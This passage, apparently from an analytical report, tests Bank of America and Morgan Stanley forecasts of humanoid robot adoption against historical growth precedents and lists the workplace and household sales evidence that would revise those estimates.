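Some of these technologies grew by about 35% a year or more, but none did so for 34 years. The stock of robots in Japan's factories grew almost that fast for two decades, then by only about a fifth in total over the next thirty years. Mobile phone adoption in the United States grew faster, but over 16 years, and operators often gave handsets away.

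Average growth rates also hide the years in which a forecast requires the fastest growth. Bank of America's forecasts of yearly shipments from 2024 to 2035 add up to 29 million robots. Reaching 300 million in use by 2040 would then require shipments to grow by about 63% a year, to roughly 115 million in 2040, even if no robot wore out. But the forecast has shipment growth slowing to 43% by 2035. Growth would have to speed up again after more than a decade of rapid expansion, which an ordinary Bass curve does not allow.

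Sales could still surge a second time if household sales rose rapidly in the late 2030s and added to workplace sales. Bank of America expects homes to adopt robots after workplaces do. The forecast requires only about 12% growth a year after 2040, so most of the risk to it is in the five years before then.

Morgan Stanley forecasts less abrupt growth at that stage. It expects the number of robots to rise from 13 million in 2035 to 1 billion in 2050, or about 34% a year, which is close to the Japanese precedent but on a far larger scale. The bank expects only 80 million of the billion to be in homes.

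The 3 billion robots that Bank of America forecasts would amount to about 0.3 per person worldwide, compared with 0.2 cars and 0.9 smartphones today, according to Outlook Business' *Humanoid Robots Could Cost Just $13,000 by 2035*. With 62% of them in homes, there would be nearly one household robot for every five people. That would require mass adoption in middle-income countries. These countries have widely adopted phones but not dishwashers, and a robot at $13,000 would cost far more than a dishwasher.

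The 3 billion forecast is therefore best read as what might happen if robots became cheap and able to do most physical work. It would be a poor central estimate for a factory owner deciding how much to build in 2027.

### Observations that would change the ranges

For workplaces, the most useful evidence would be repeat orders from factories that have used humanoids for at least a year without a subsidy. Factories and warehouses received 18% of shipments in the first half of 2026. If their share rose above half while total shipments kept growing, the production-limited forecast would become much more plausible. The growth in total shipments matters because the share could also rise just because theme parks stopped buying. Payback times of under a year in ordinary warehouses would be even stronger evidence, especially if the employers published the robots' working hours and repair costs.

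In homes, the main things to watch are how many customers keep Neo after the six-month minimum subscription and how much remote help they need. If most stayed for a second year and needed less than an hour of remote help a week, the 31% market would be a better assumption than the 5% one. A price cut to $5,000 would not justify the same change if the robot still needed constant help. It would also help to know how many people who put down $200 eventually paid in full.

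The number of manufacturers is a weaker sign of takeoff than it would normally be, because China's subsidies and cheap loans can attract companies before there are customers. Bank of America Institute counted over 50 companies developing humanoids in January 2026. That would suggest takeoff is near if the link that Agarwal and Bayus found between new firms and takeoff holds for robots, but many of these companies may have entered more because of government policy than demand.

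Percentage growth will also be misleading at first. Sales rose by over 400% on average in the year a product took off, but household humanoids are starting from almost nothing, so their sales will probably rise by more than that in the first full year of deliveries, whether or not the public wants them. A second or third year of rapid growth with no waiting list would be much better evidence of demand.

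Early sales should change forecasts for the next few years long before they change estimates of the final market. Maier and Scherer could not estimate the eventual number of electric cars from German data, so they fixed it at 41 million. Once they included the sales record, other values gave similar forecasts up to 2040. If household robots take off in 2030, a few years of sales could likewise make the 2040 forecast fairly reliable but leave the 2060 forecast almost as uncertain as before.
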